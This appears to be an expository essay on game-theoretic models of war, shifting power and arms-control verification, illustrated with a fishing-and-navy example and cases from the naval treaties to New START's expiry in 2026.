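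The two sides do not settle before the twelfth battle because the prospect of peace soon afterwards would make a surprise attack worthwhile. After 11 battles, 50 units remain, and an equal split would give each side 25. A surprise attack is worth about 28.3, because both sides know that they will make peace after one more battle. They therefore fight the twelfth battle, after which an equal split gives each side 24. An attack would now start a run of seven battles before the next opportunity for peace. That makes it worth slightly less than 24, so neither side attacks and the peace holds.

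The sides can't credibly threaten to fight to the end, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity. If the threat were credible, they could make peace after only five battles. Fighting eventually makes peace possible by destroying resources. With less left to win, there is less to gain from a surprise attack, so a weaker threat is enough to deter it.

The example shows that a war over a commitment problem can end in a negotiated peace, but it does not reproduce the historical pattern. With an 18 per cent chance of collapse in each battle, only about 9 per cent of such wars would reach the settlement. If each side started with 25 units, the settlement would come after seven battles, and about a quarter of the wars would reach it.

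The result also depends on whether the cost of fighting is proportional to the benefits or fixed. Powell assumes that a fight destroys a fixed share of the benefits. If a war halved B, it would halve both the shift and the surplus, and the parties would be no closer to a deal. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, each battle costs a fixed amount, so the cost of fighting grows relative to the benefits that remain. Real wars probably have costs of both kinds.

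Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect their answer to carry over to shifts that do not come from surprise. For a growing navy, though, a simpler answer may be that party 2 can stop fighting once it has sunk the half-built ships, and something like the old treaty can work again until party 1 is ready to rebuild them.

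## Deals over the source of the advantage itself

In most of the examples so far, the navy grew on its own and the catch had no effect on who would win a war. But what parties divide is often a source of strength. A country that gains fishing grounds may also gain harbours, revenue and sailors, and next year it can demand more because it is more likely to win a war. The same is true of firms that threaten each other with a price war, if a firm with a larger market share does better in one.

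Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that this kind of bargaining usually does not end in war, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, which gives party 2 a reason to fight over the first one.

### A series of small concessions

Let x be the share of the waters that party 1 controls. Each season, party 1 announces a new division, xₜ, and party 2 either accepts it or fights. If they fight, party 1 wins everything for good with probability p(xₜ₋₁). This probability depends on last season's division because party 1 has not yet had time to turn its new waters into ships. If party 2 accepts, party 1's chance of winning a war next season is p(xₜ). War imposes a one-off loss, c2, on party 2 instead of destroying a share d of the benefits.

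Party 1 asks for as much as party 2 will tolerate, which is the division that satisfies

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c2 = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c2]

The left side is what party 2 can expect from fighting now. The right side is what it gets by accepting, which is this season's catch from the waters it keeps plus the discounted value of fighting next season at slightly worse odds. Accepting also delays the damage of a war, so party 2 will tolerate a small enough loss.

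If p(x) is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in territory makes only a tiny change in the odds, party 1 can always find a division that party 2 is just willing to accept. Party 1 sometimes has to give up waters to do so, but it still prefers this to war, because war is wasteful and party 1 keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding it. Fearon proves that the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium and that no war occurs in it, even though party 2 never gets a promise that the demands will stop.

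The effect on future power makes party 2 more stubborn. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the waters, δ = 0.9, and a war costs party 2 the equivalent of half a season's total catch (c2 = 0.5). If the division had no effect on power, party 1 could immediately take an extra 5 per cent of the waters, and would then stop. Because the division does affect power, party 1 can take only 0.5 per cent a season and needs ten seasons to gain as much, but it then keeps going. Starting from a third of the waters, it would take them all in well over a hundred seasons, without a war.

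### Where the concessions lead

Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly territory affects the odds. Fearon works this out for a straight-line relationship,

p(x) = ½ + b(x − ½)

with p never going below 0 or above 1. The slope, b, measures how much an extra piece of territory improves the odds. He calls the situation defence-dominant if b is below 1 and offence-dominant if it is above 1. There is then one division at which neither side gives ground,

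x* = ½ + c2(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

and each season the distance from x* is multiplied by b/(1 − δ + δb). If b is below 1, this factor is also below 1, so the division moves towards x*. If b is above 1, it moves away.

With δ = 0.9 and c2 = 0.5, x* is 0.6 when b = 0.5 and 0.45 when b = 2. Party 1's share of the waters then changes as follows:

| Season | b = 0.5, starting from a third | b = 2, starting from a half | b = 2, starting from a third |
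|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 35.8% | 50.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 43.4% | 51.5% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 53.4% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 56.0% | 58.9% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 59.4% | 100% | 5.0% |

When b = 0.5, fighting immediately is worth 5.33 to party 2. If party 2 accepts the first concession instead, it keeps 64.2 per cent of the catch this season and can expect 5.21 from fighting next season. Accepting is therefore also worth 5.33 (0.642 + 0.9 × 5.21), so party 2 has no reason to fight immediately.

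With b = 0.5, party 1's share levels off at 60 per cent. If it had started at 80 per cent, it would have fallen to the same level. Party 2's odds fall only half as fast as its share of the waters, so it becomes more willing to fight as it loses more of them, until party 1 can't take any more. Party 1 ends up with more than half because it makes all the offers, and this advantage shrinks as the parties become more patient.

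With b = 2, a small difference in the starting shares decides which party ends up with all or nearly all the waters. If party 1 starts with half, it gains only 0.3 percentage points at first, but each gain makes a larger one possible, and it has all the waters after about 35 seasons. Party 2 gives up the last quarter of the waters in about two seasons, because by then it would lose more in a war than it could hope to win. If party 1 starts with a third, it has to give up waters even though it makes every offer. It is left with 5 per cent, which is too little for party 2 to fight a war over.

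No war occurs in any of these examples, but party 2 can still end up with nothing after accepting every division it is offered. Avoiding war is therefore a weak test of whether a deal protects the weaker side.

Fearon shows that much of this pattern holds under any bargaining procedure in which either side can fight in any season, not just when party 1 makes all the offers. This result assumes that the parties avoid war, that each would rather fight than live with some of the possible divisions, and that the division always moves in the same direction. Under defence dominance, the division ends up roughly equal unless the parties start very unequal. Under offence dominance, a clearly unequal start leads to the near or total elimination of the weaker side, but if the parties start roughly equal, the outcome depends on the bargaining procedure.

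### When one piece changes the odds

The peaceful result depends on party 1 being able to make small demands that don't sharply raise its odds of winning. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. Each can defend itself easily while it holds the whole of its own bank, but a state that loses any of its bank is open to rapid conquest, so no concession at the river is small. Party 1 would like to promise to take one field on the far side and stop there, but both sides know that holding the field would let it demand everything.

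A jump in the odds of winning causes war only if party 1 is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight at its current odds than live with the current division forever. Otherwise, party 2 can refuse to give ground without provoking a war. A long series of peaceful concessions can therefore end in war when it reaches a point, such as the river, where the odds jump.

Territory that comes only in fixed pieces has the same effect, because even the smallest concession causes a jump in power. If the parties are patient enough, party 2 will fight rather than give a dissatisfied party 1 even one piece, however small. When both sides are equally good at turning territory into military strength, Fearon finds that war comes at moderate imbalances of power, while rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful.

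In his game, a jump of any size can cause war between patient parties. Powell says this result would be important if it were robust, because rivers and mountain ranges are common. He attributes it to war causing a one-off loss. As the parties become more patient, the benefits at stake grow without limit while the loss from fighting stays the same, so the loss becomes negligible by comparison. If fighting instead destroys a share d of the benefits, he finds that very patient parties go to war only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d). With d = 0.2, that is 0.25, the same limit as for a growing navy.

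Powell notes in an appendix that the limit applies only when the side that makes the offers is also the side that has to concede. That side keeps the bargaining surplus, which partly offsets its loss of power. If the dissatisfied side makes the offers, it takes the surplus, and a jump of any size can still cause war between patient parties.

A capability that is decisive only once it is complete creates the same kind of jump. Suppose party 1 needs ten warships to close the waters, and only party 2 makes the engines. With nine ships, party 1's chance of winning is still 0.3, but the tenth raises it to 0.8. Party 2 can sell nine sets of engines at an ordinary price, but it cannot safely sell the tenth set at any price party 1 could credibly offer, because it would do better to fight than to accept a rise that large.

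Party 2 can refuse to sell the engines as long as party 1 is content. Under the original treaty it is, because a third of the catch is worth 3.3 to it and a fight only 2.4. If the treaty gave party 1 only a fifth, worth 2, party 1 would be dissatisfied, but party 2 could satisfy it by raising that share to 24 per cent. They would have to fight only if party 2 had nothing but the engines to offer. Concessions that do not affect power are therefore safer, when they are available.

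### Capping the rise

If a large shift in power would lead to a war that both sides want to avoid, they could also negotiate over the shift itself. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) objects that most models of war leave out this possibility.

The navy that raises party 1's chance from 0.3 to 0.8 illustrates his point. Suppose party 1 agrees to build a smaller fleet that raises its chance only to 0.6. Its best offer today is then 5.68, instead of 4.24 with the full navy. Party 2 expects 5.6 from an attack, slightly less than the new offer, so a deal is possible.

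Party 1 also gains from the cap. If party 2 attacks, party 1 can expect 2.4. With the cap, it gets at least 4.32, even if it hands over this season's whole catch and takes only its fighting value, 4.8, from next season on. But if party 1 will dictate the terms once it is stronger, the cap has to be much lower, about 0.36.

Chadefaux makes the general argument with a two-round game. The parties bargain over a territory and the military resources that determine their odds of winning a war in the next round. He proves that they never go to war. They can always leave the military resources where they are and divide the territory in line with the current odds, and both prefer that to paying for a war. The result follows quite directly from his assumption that nothing outside the bargain affects the balance of power.

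Chadefaux finds many examples of such bargaining. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul deliberately kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He suspects that the recorded cases understate how common this is, because a government that expects a violent response may never start building. He may well be right, but such restraint is very hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in building.

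### Where war comes back

Chadefaux then looks for conditions under which bargaining over power fails. The simplest is that some sources of strength, such as morale, training and knowledge, can't be handed over. He doesn't think this matters much, because these sources count mainly in combination with material resources, and a party can offset its skill by giving up more ships. His argument seems less convincing for knowledge of how to build ships, since a country that scraps its fleet can still use that knowledge to build another.

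Military resources may also come in pieces too large to trade precisely, as with a state's first nuclear weapon. The rising state may have to choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one large enough to make it the declining side.

The parties may also be unable to separate power from the benefits they care about. Chadefaux suggests that China, for example, might not agree to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Similarly, in Fearon's game, the same territory provides both income and strength. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's peaceful result depends on both sides being equally patient.

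A small example based on his model shows why. There are two seasons, and party 2 makes the offers. It would win a war today with probability 0.6, and a war costs each side 0.05. If party 2 holds a share y of the waters this season, its chance of winning a war next season is y². When both sides value the two seasons equally, y = 0.7 prevents war. Party 2 gets a total of 1.24 instead of the 1.15 it would get from fighting, and party 1 gets 0.76 instead of 0.75.

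Suppose party 1 cares only about this season. It will fight rather than let party 2 keep more than 0.65 of the waters. But with that share, party 2's chance of winning next season drops to 0.42, and peace is worth only about 1.12 to it, so party 2 prefers to fight. Party 2 needs a larger share now to protect itself later, and party 1 is too impatient to give it up.

Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. He admits that a government's patience is hard to observe, so this remains a guess.

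A deal is harder to reach if party 1 also needs its fleet to bargain with a third country over other waters, because a cap that reassures party 2 weakens party 1 against that country. The faster party 2 is declining, the more party 1 has to give up to reassure it. Party 1 may then prefer to fight party 2, especially since victory would strengthen it against the third country. The model behind this argument rules out alliances, which could make fighting more or less likely.

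Finally, domestic opposition may prevent leaders from making or keeping such a bargain. In 1930, someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after he signed another naval agreement in London. Chadefaux writes that many right-wing politicians and the army saw the agreement as a betrayal. Even a leader who survives a backlash cannot bind a successor who values the fleet for its own sake.

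### Who enforces the cap

A promise not to build a navy can fail for the same reason as a promise to share the fish. Real governments can sign a limit and then exceed it. Chadefaux's model rules this out, because the agreed division of military resources sets the odds for the next round and neither side can build anything in between.

A promise not to build does have one advantage over a promise to share, because party 1 would have to break it while party 1 is still weak and party 2 can still punish it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not from economic growth. They argue that if the other side can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. Party 2 would then enforce the cap itself through that threat.

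That threat is less effective once party 1 has made part of its rise. Suppose party 1 reaches 0.6, as agreed, and then openly starts building towards 0.8. Party 2's fighting value is now only 3.2, and party 1 can credibly offer it up to 4.24 not to attack, so party 1 can break the cap without being attacked. Party 2 can foresee this before agreeing to anything. If it expects party 1 to reach 0.8 in two seasons, the most it can get from peace is 10 − 0.81 × 6.4, or about 4.8, so it attacks today. With these numbers, the cap has to keep party 1 at 0.6 until the fourth season from now.

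Party 2 therefore has good reason to prefer physical limits to written ones. If party 1 demolishes its large shipyards and would need four seasons to replace them, party 2 does not have to trust party 1 during that time. A written limit on the number of ships gives no such delay if the shipyards are still standing.

The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951, shows how limited an outside enforcer's power can be. It put coal and steel, both essential to war, under a common High Authority that could fine members for breaking the rules. Chadefaux notes that the Authority had no physical means of making them comply. He thinks that its monitoring could still give early warning, and that the rules were precise enough that any sustained breach would clearly be deliberate. France would still have had to decide how to respond to such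 a breach.

Early warning is possible only if somebody can see the building work. Debs and Monteiro argue that a state that can arm in secret may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Party 1 could therefore keep to the cap and still be attacked because its rival wrongly suspects it of building extra ships.

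## What verification can and cannot do

Party 2 would have less reason for such suspicions if it could see inside party 1's shipyards. Verification is any means by which one party checks that another is keeping a deal, from satellite photographs to inspectors who live at the factory gate. It protects party 2 only if party 2 discovers a breach before the new ships can fight and is then able and willing to respond.

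Public debate has often focused on detecting violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written when a nuclear test ban was the main proposal under discussion, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

### Catching a breach in time

The time between starting to break a deal and having a usable advantage is the breakout time. Suppose party 1 secretly starts building a navy that takes n seasons to finish, and party 2 has a chance q of discovering the work in each season. Party 1 gets through all n seasons unnoticed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that party 2 catches it in time is

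1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Let G be what party 1 gains if it finishes and L what it loses if party 2 catches it first. Cheating does not pay if

G/L ≤ 1/(1 − q)ⁿ − 1

With q = 0.3 and a breakout time of three seasons, party 2 catches the breach in time with probability 0.66. That deters party 1 if its gain is less than about 1.9 times its loss. If party 1 can finish in a single season, the probability drops to 0.30 and the gain has to be less than 0.43 times the loss. The table gives the chance of catching a breach in time and, in brackets, the largest gain that this chance can deter, as a multiple of the loss.

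| Chance of discovery per season | 1 season to break out | 3 seasons | 7 seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.27 (0.37) | 0.52 (1.1) |
| 0.3 | 0.30 (0.43) | 0.66 (1.9) | 0.92 (11) |
| 0.6 | 0.60 (1.5) | 0.94 (15) | 0.998 (over 600) |

Under the original fishing treaty, party 1's share is worth 3.3. If party 2 catches it building and attacks, party 1 can expect 2.4, so it loses about 0.9. A finished navy that raises its chance of winning to 0.8 is worth at least 6.4, a gain of about 3.1. The gain is more than three times the loss, and with q = 0.3 party 2 needs at least five seasons' warning to deter it. (This leaves out discounting, which makes a distant navy less tempting.)

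Slower building can protect party 2 as much as better spying. If the treaty makes party 1 scrap enough dockyards to stretch the breakout time from one season to three, that helps party 2 as much as raising q from 0.3 to 0.66.

The formula overstates the chance of detection because it treats each season as an independent chance. Inspectors who overlook a hidden dockyard in the first season will probably overlook it in the third. Party 2 also uses up part of the breakout time deciding what to do. If party 1 needs three seasons to break out, and party 2 needs two to confirm the evidence and send its fleet, only a discovery in the first season leaves party 2 enough time.

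### What happens after detection

In a 1961 article, Iklé warned that a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response to its breach, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He expected little from world opinion, which has a short memory. The injured government might also be unwilling to jeopardise other policies over a breach that had already happened. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably not work without military measures behind them.

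Iklé distinguished military measures that return the parties to where they stood before the agreement from measures that go further and punish the violator. Restoring the old balance is a poor deterrent. A party that expects nothing worse loses nothing if it is caught (L = 0), so it has an incentive to cheat unless detection is certain. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To threaten real punishment, the injured country must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

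Even good detection can fail to deter a breach if the response is uncertain. Suppose party 2 catches a breach in time with probability 0.66 but acts on only half of its discoveries. Party 1 then faces a 0.33 chance of punishment, and the largest gain that party 2 can deter falls from 1.9 times the loss to about 0.5 times. Even if party 2 detected every breach, responding only half the time would deter gains no larger than the loss. Party 2 would do better to keep the 0.66 detection rate and respond to every breach it catches.

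Roberts thinks agreements with many members have in some ways made it harder to organise a response to a breach, because a breach rarely threatens every member. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Members may also doubt the accuser's evidence. In the 1980s, the United States failed to convince many of its friends that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. But Roberts points out that allies may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

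### When party 2 finds nothing

The fishing example shows how a failed search can lead to the mistaken attack that Debs and Monteiro warn about.

Suppose party 2 thinks there is an even chance that party 1 is secretly finishing a navy that will be ready next season. Party 2's agents had a 30 per cent chance of discovering such work, and they have found nothing. This lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating only to 0.35/0.85, or 41 per cent. Waiting is worth 6.7 to party 2 if party 1 is honest and at most 3.9 if it is not, while attacking is worth 5.6. Party 2 therefore does better to attack if the chance of cheating is above about 39 per cent, so it attacks even though party 1 is probably innocent. If its agents had had a 60 per cent chance of discovering the work, its estimate would have fallen to 29 per cent and it would not have attacked.

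The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed a similar logic. After the war, investigators found that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2002 that the programmes were continuing, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). The agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

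Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq was not pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site continuously, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the question at modest cost. But it worked under an American occupation, which Iraq would almost certainly not have accepted in peacetime. Why a government with nothing to hide would keep inspectors out still needs explaining.

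### Why an honest party may refuse inspectors

Inspectors who come to look for warships will also see the harbour defences. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure party 2 that party 1 is complying, but not so much that party 2 would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

In the model, party 2 starts each season by either offering a division of the catch or taking a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If party 2 makes an offer, party 1 decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If party 1 accepts, it can spend k trying to build a navy, which succeeds with probability μ. Everyone can see a finished navy. If the attempt fails, party 2 still learns of it with probability q before the next season, and it never gets a false alarm. The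 probability q is higher if party 1 is open to monitoring.

A navy raises party 1's fighting value and lowers party 2's. Opening up to inspectors may do the opposite:

M1(armed) > M1(closed) ≥ M1(open)

M2(open) ≥ M2(closed) > M2(armed)

With the usual numbers, B = 10 and δ = 0.9, the fighting values are 2.4 for party 1 and 5.6 for party 2 while party 1 is unarmed and closed. A navy would raise party 1's value to 6.4. Suppose each attempt costs 0.1 and has a 0.3 chance of success.

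Without a deal, party 1 builds, because a season of building uses up only 0.1, much less than the expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.08. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman give the exact condition for party 2 to respond with force. Party 1 could secure 4.4 by building every season until it succeeded, even if party 2 offered it no fish in the meantime. Party 2 can secure 5.6 by fighting. These amounts add up to 10, but all the building is expected to leave only 9.73 to share, so party 2 attacks. Party 1 would keep its gates shut to protect its position in a war, even though everybody knows what it is doing.

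Both sides would prefer a deal in which party 1 does not build and party 2 gives it a better share. If party 1 stays closed, such a deal is possible when

δ[μ + (1 − μ)q]S ≥ δμ[M1(armed) − M1(closed)] − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. S is the surplus from avoiding war, here 2, and the most that party 2 can offer as a reward for compliance. Party 1 loses that reward if party 2 catches it cheating or if the finished navy reveals the cheating. With these numbers, party 2 has to discover at least 35 per cent of failed attempts. If its spies and satellites discover only 20 per cent, it needs inspectors.

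Once inspectors have been inside, the deal has to satisfy a further condition:

1 + δM2(open) + δ[μM1(armed) + (1 − μ)M1(closed)] − k ≤ B

With inspections in place, party 2 can attack with better information, and party 1 can throw the inspectors out and start building. The deal has to create enough value for each party to prefer it to that option.

Suppose the inspectors would discover 60 per cent of failed attempts, and what they learn about the harbour raises party 2's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.75. Party 2 now insists on 6.0 instead of 5.6. That leaves less to reward party 1 with, so the inspectors have to discover at least 43 per cent of failed attempts for the deal to hold. It holds here because they would discover 60 per cent.

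If the same inspectors raise party 2's chance of winning to 0.85, party 2 insists on 6.8, which leaves at most 3.2 for party 1. Complying from next season is worth at most 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88 to party 1 today. Expelling the inspectors and starting to build is worth 3.14, even though party 2 would attack if the first attempt failed. No division therefore satisfies both sides. With these numbers, the deal fails if inspections raise party 2's chance of winning above about 0.81.

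Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed only whether party 1 was building, the parties could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. If party 2 sees every breach immediately, they argue, it is no worse off militarily with a deal than without one, and both sides save the cost of arming. On this view, hidden arming leads to war only because party 2 can't promise not to misuse what it would see if party 1 opened up.

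This claim depends on the assumption that a single period of building is unlikely to succeed, which gives party 2 time to react. In the fishing example, no deal is possible if party 1 has more than about a 0.53 chance of finishing the navy in one season. This is true even if party 2 discovers every failed attempt, because it would learn of a successful one too late to respond.

### How well the cases fit

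Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him while inspectors were searching his country for weapons. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

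Iraq differs from the model, in which both sides understand why party 1 wants to keep inspectors out. Many American officials did not understand Iraq's reasons and took its obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because full transparency would not have saved Saddam if Washington also wanted to remove him for other reasons.

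The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new battleship. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but they mattered little. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers.

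Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after 1919, where even the French admitted that the system worked. But Germany had lost a war and had little choice. Britain refused inspections for itself because its military stocks had run dangerously low and it did not want anyone to know. Ministers worried especially about France, which relied on a British guarantee of protection against Germany. This fits the general idea that monitoring exposes weakness, but Britain feared losing an ally's confidence, while the danger in the model is that the inspecting side gains an edge in a fight.

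Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in American Cold War documents from as early as 1951, when a CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. Their best evidence comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, because the same two governments failed to reach a deal in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987. These missiles moved on trucks and could escape satellites at night, so a ban needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors could visit its most sensitive factories.

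In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production plant. A sensor at the gate would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet inspectors would get similar access, and both governments found this acceptable. Negotiators have used the same approach since, for example in the nuclear deal with Iran, which opened reactors and centrifuge plants, but not military bases, to inspection.

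By 1987 there was a new inspection plan, and Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. That supports Coe and Vaynman's claim that a milder trade-off made the treaty possible, but it also shows that officials may use security as a pretext, so the archival record of what governments said about inspections does not always explain why they refused them.

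The three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off could matter a great deal even if it existed nowhere else. But it did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because some of these governments wanted a larger force than their rivals would ever have agreed to, with or without inspectors.

### Technologies with civilian uses

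Almost every military technology has some civilian use, but this is a much bigger problem for some treaties than for others. The size of the problem depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, since the parties have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish. It also depends on how widely armies and industries use the technology, since wider use means inspectors will see more things other than what they came to check.

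Nuclear fuel is hard to monitor from a distance because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and satellite images can locate the plant but not show which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so inspectors who visit them learn little about either. When West Germany was negotiating over inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, its officials worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear industry but did not raise any wider danger to their defences.

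Warships are the reverse case. A shipyard may contain many secrets, but battleships look so different from freighters that other countries can count the battleships without entering the yard.

Arms control for satellites became difficult during the 1970s for two reasons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by then armies and companies were using satellites for many purposes. The Soviet Union and the United States tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could expose too much about American military satellites. Cyber weapons and drones have the same two problems, and artificial intelligence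 probably will too.

A technology can also become easier to control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the agreement. The silos and the satellites probably both helped, but it is hard to say which mattered more because the two changes happened at about the same time.

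If parties can't verify who has a technology, they can still agree to ban some uses of it. For example, a ban on attacking satellites is easier to verify than a ban on craft that could attack them. However, one party would learn that the other had broken the ban only when the attack happened. That may be tolerable if it can still retaliate, but the ban doesn't protect it against a capability whose first use gives the other party a decisive advantage.

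### The expiry of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2011, and the two governments extended it for five years in 2021. According to Al-Ahed News' *Kremlin Warns of Extremely Dangerous Nuclear Arms Control Vacuum*, each side could deploy no more than 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and each accepted on-site verification.

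New START's limits were high, which made them easier to police than a ban. Coe and Vaynman point out that a few hidden weapons matter much less when the other side has a hundred than when it has none. Inspectors were still useful, because a satellite can count silos but not the warheads on a missile. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation while promising to respect the numerical limits, so the treaty's final years were a poor test of what inspectors can do.

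New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia had not agreed on a replacement. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead limit for another year. The Trump administration wanted an agreement that included China, and Russia wanted any future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Better inspections would not have met either demand. A limit that reassures Russia also restricts what the United States can build against China, much as a limit on party 1's fleet would restrict what it could use in its dispute with a third country.

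Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. The talks do not seem to have got far. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

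Russia has also suggested that the United States wanted to avoid limits on its arsenal. In *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy Gennady Gatilov blamed the failure to extend the treaty on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant stored warheads that the United States could load onto existing missiles. He has an interest in blaming the other side, and Russia has warheads in reserve too. But such reserves do shorten the breakout time, because a country can load a warhead much faster than it can build a missile, and its rival is less likely to notice without inspectors.

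There was still no replacement in late October 2026. Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* reported that on 19 October Trump said he was open to discussing nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi if the three met at the Asia-Pacific summit in China in November. The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should resume urgently and called the situation extremely dangerous.

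## How mutual dependence changes the incentives

Even if inspectors miss a breach until party 1's navy is too strong to fight, party 2 may still have something that party 1 wants. Interdependence means that each party loses something of value if the other stops cooperating. Suppose party 1's boats land their fish at party 2's canneries, which burn party 1's coal. A war would end both trades, so the winner would get all the waters but earn less from them.

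### Two effects on the bargain

When the two parties depend on each other, both lose more by fighting, so party 2 has less reason to attack while it is still ahead. Party 1 would also gain less by breaking the deal later, so party 2 can believe more of party 1's promises.

When party 1's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.8, its best offer of 4.24 fell short of the 5.6 that party 2 expected from attacking. Now suppose that the loss of the canning and coal trade raises d, the share of the benefits that a fight destroys, from 0.2 to 0.35, while B stays at 10. Then

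M2(t) = 0.7 × 0.65 × 10 = 4.55

M1(t+1) = 0.8 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.2

and party 1's best offer is

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.2) = 5.32

The two sides can now make a deal, because party 1's best offer exceeds party 2's fighting value by 0.77. Party 2's fighting value has fallen by 1.05 and party 1's best offer has risen by 1.08. Neither change alone would have closed the original gap of 1.36.

Party 1's chance of winning must now rise by at least 0.63, up from 0.31, to break every deal. A deal would still be possible even if a navy raised that chance to 0.9.

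### When party 1 stops needing party 2

These numbers depend on party 1 needing the canneries as much after its rise as before. If it builds its own canneries along with the navy, a fight next season will again destroy only a fifth of the benefits. Party 1 can then secure 6.4 by force, and its best offer today falls back to 4.24. Party 2 expects 4.55 from a fight, so it attacks even though the two countries are trading as much as ever.

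| Share a fight destroys now | Share a fight destroys next season | Party 2's value from attacking | Party 1's best offer | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.60 | 4.24 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.55 | 5.32 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 4.55 | 4.24 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 5.60 | 5.32 | No |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 4.24 | Yes, barely |

Dependence therefore generally has to outlast the shift in power. If a fight would destroy 0.35 of the benefits today, that share can fall to about 0.24 next season before the deal breaks. The last row is an exception, because a fight today would be so destructive that party 2 accepts a future in which party 1 no longer needs it. That prevents a war, but it leaves party 2 with at most 3.6 from next season on.

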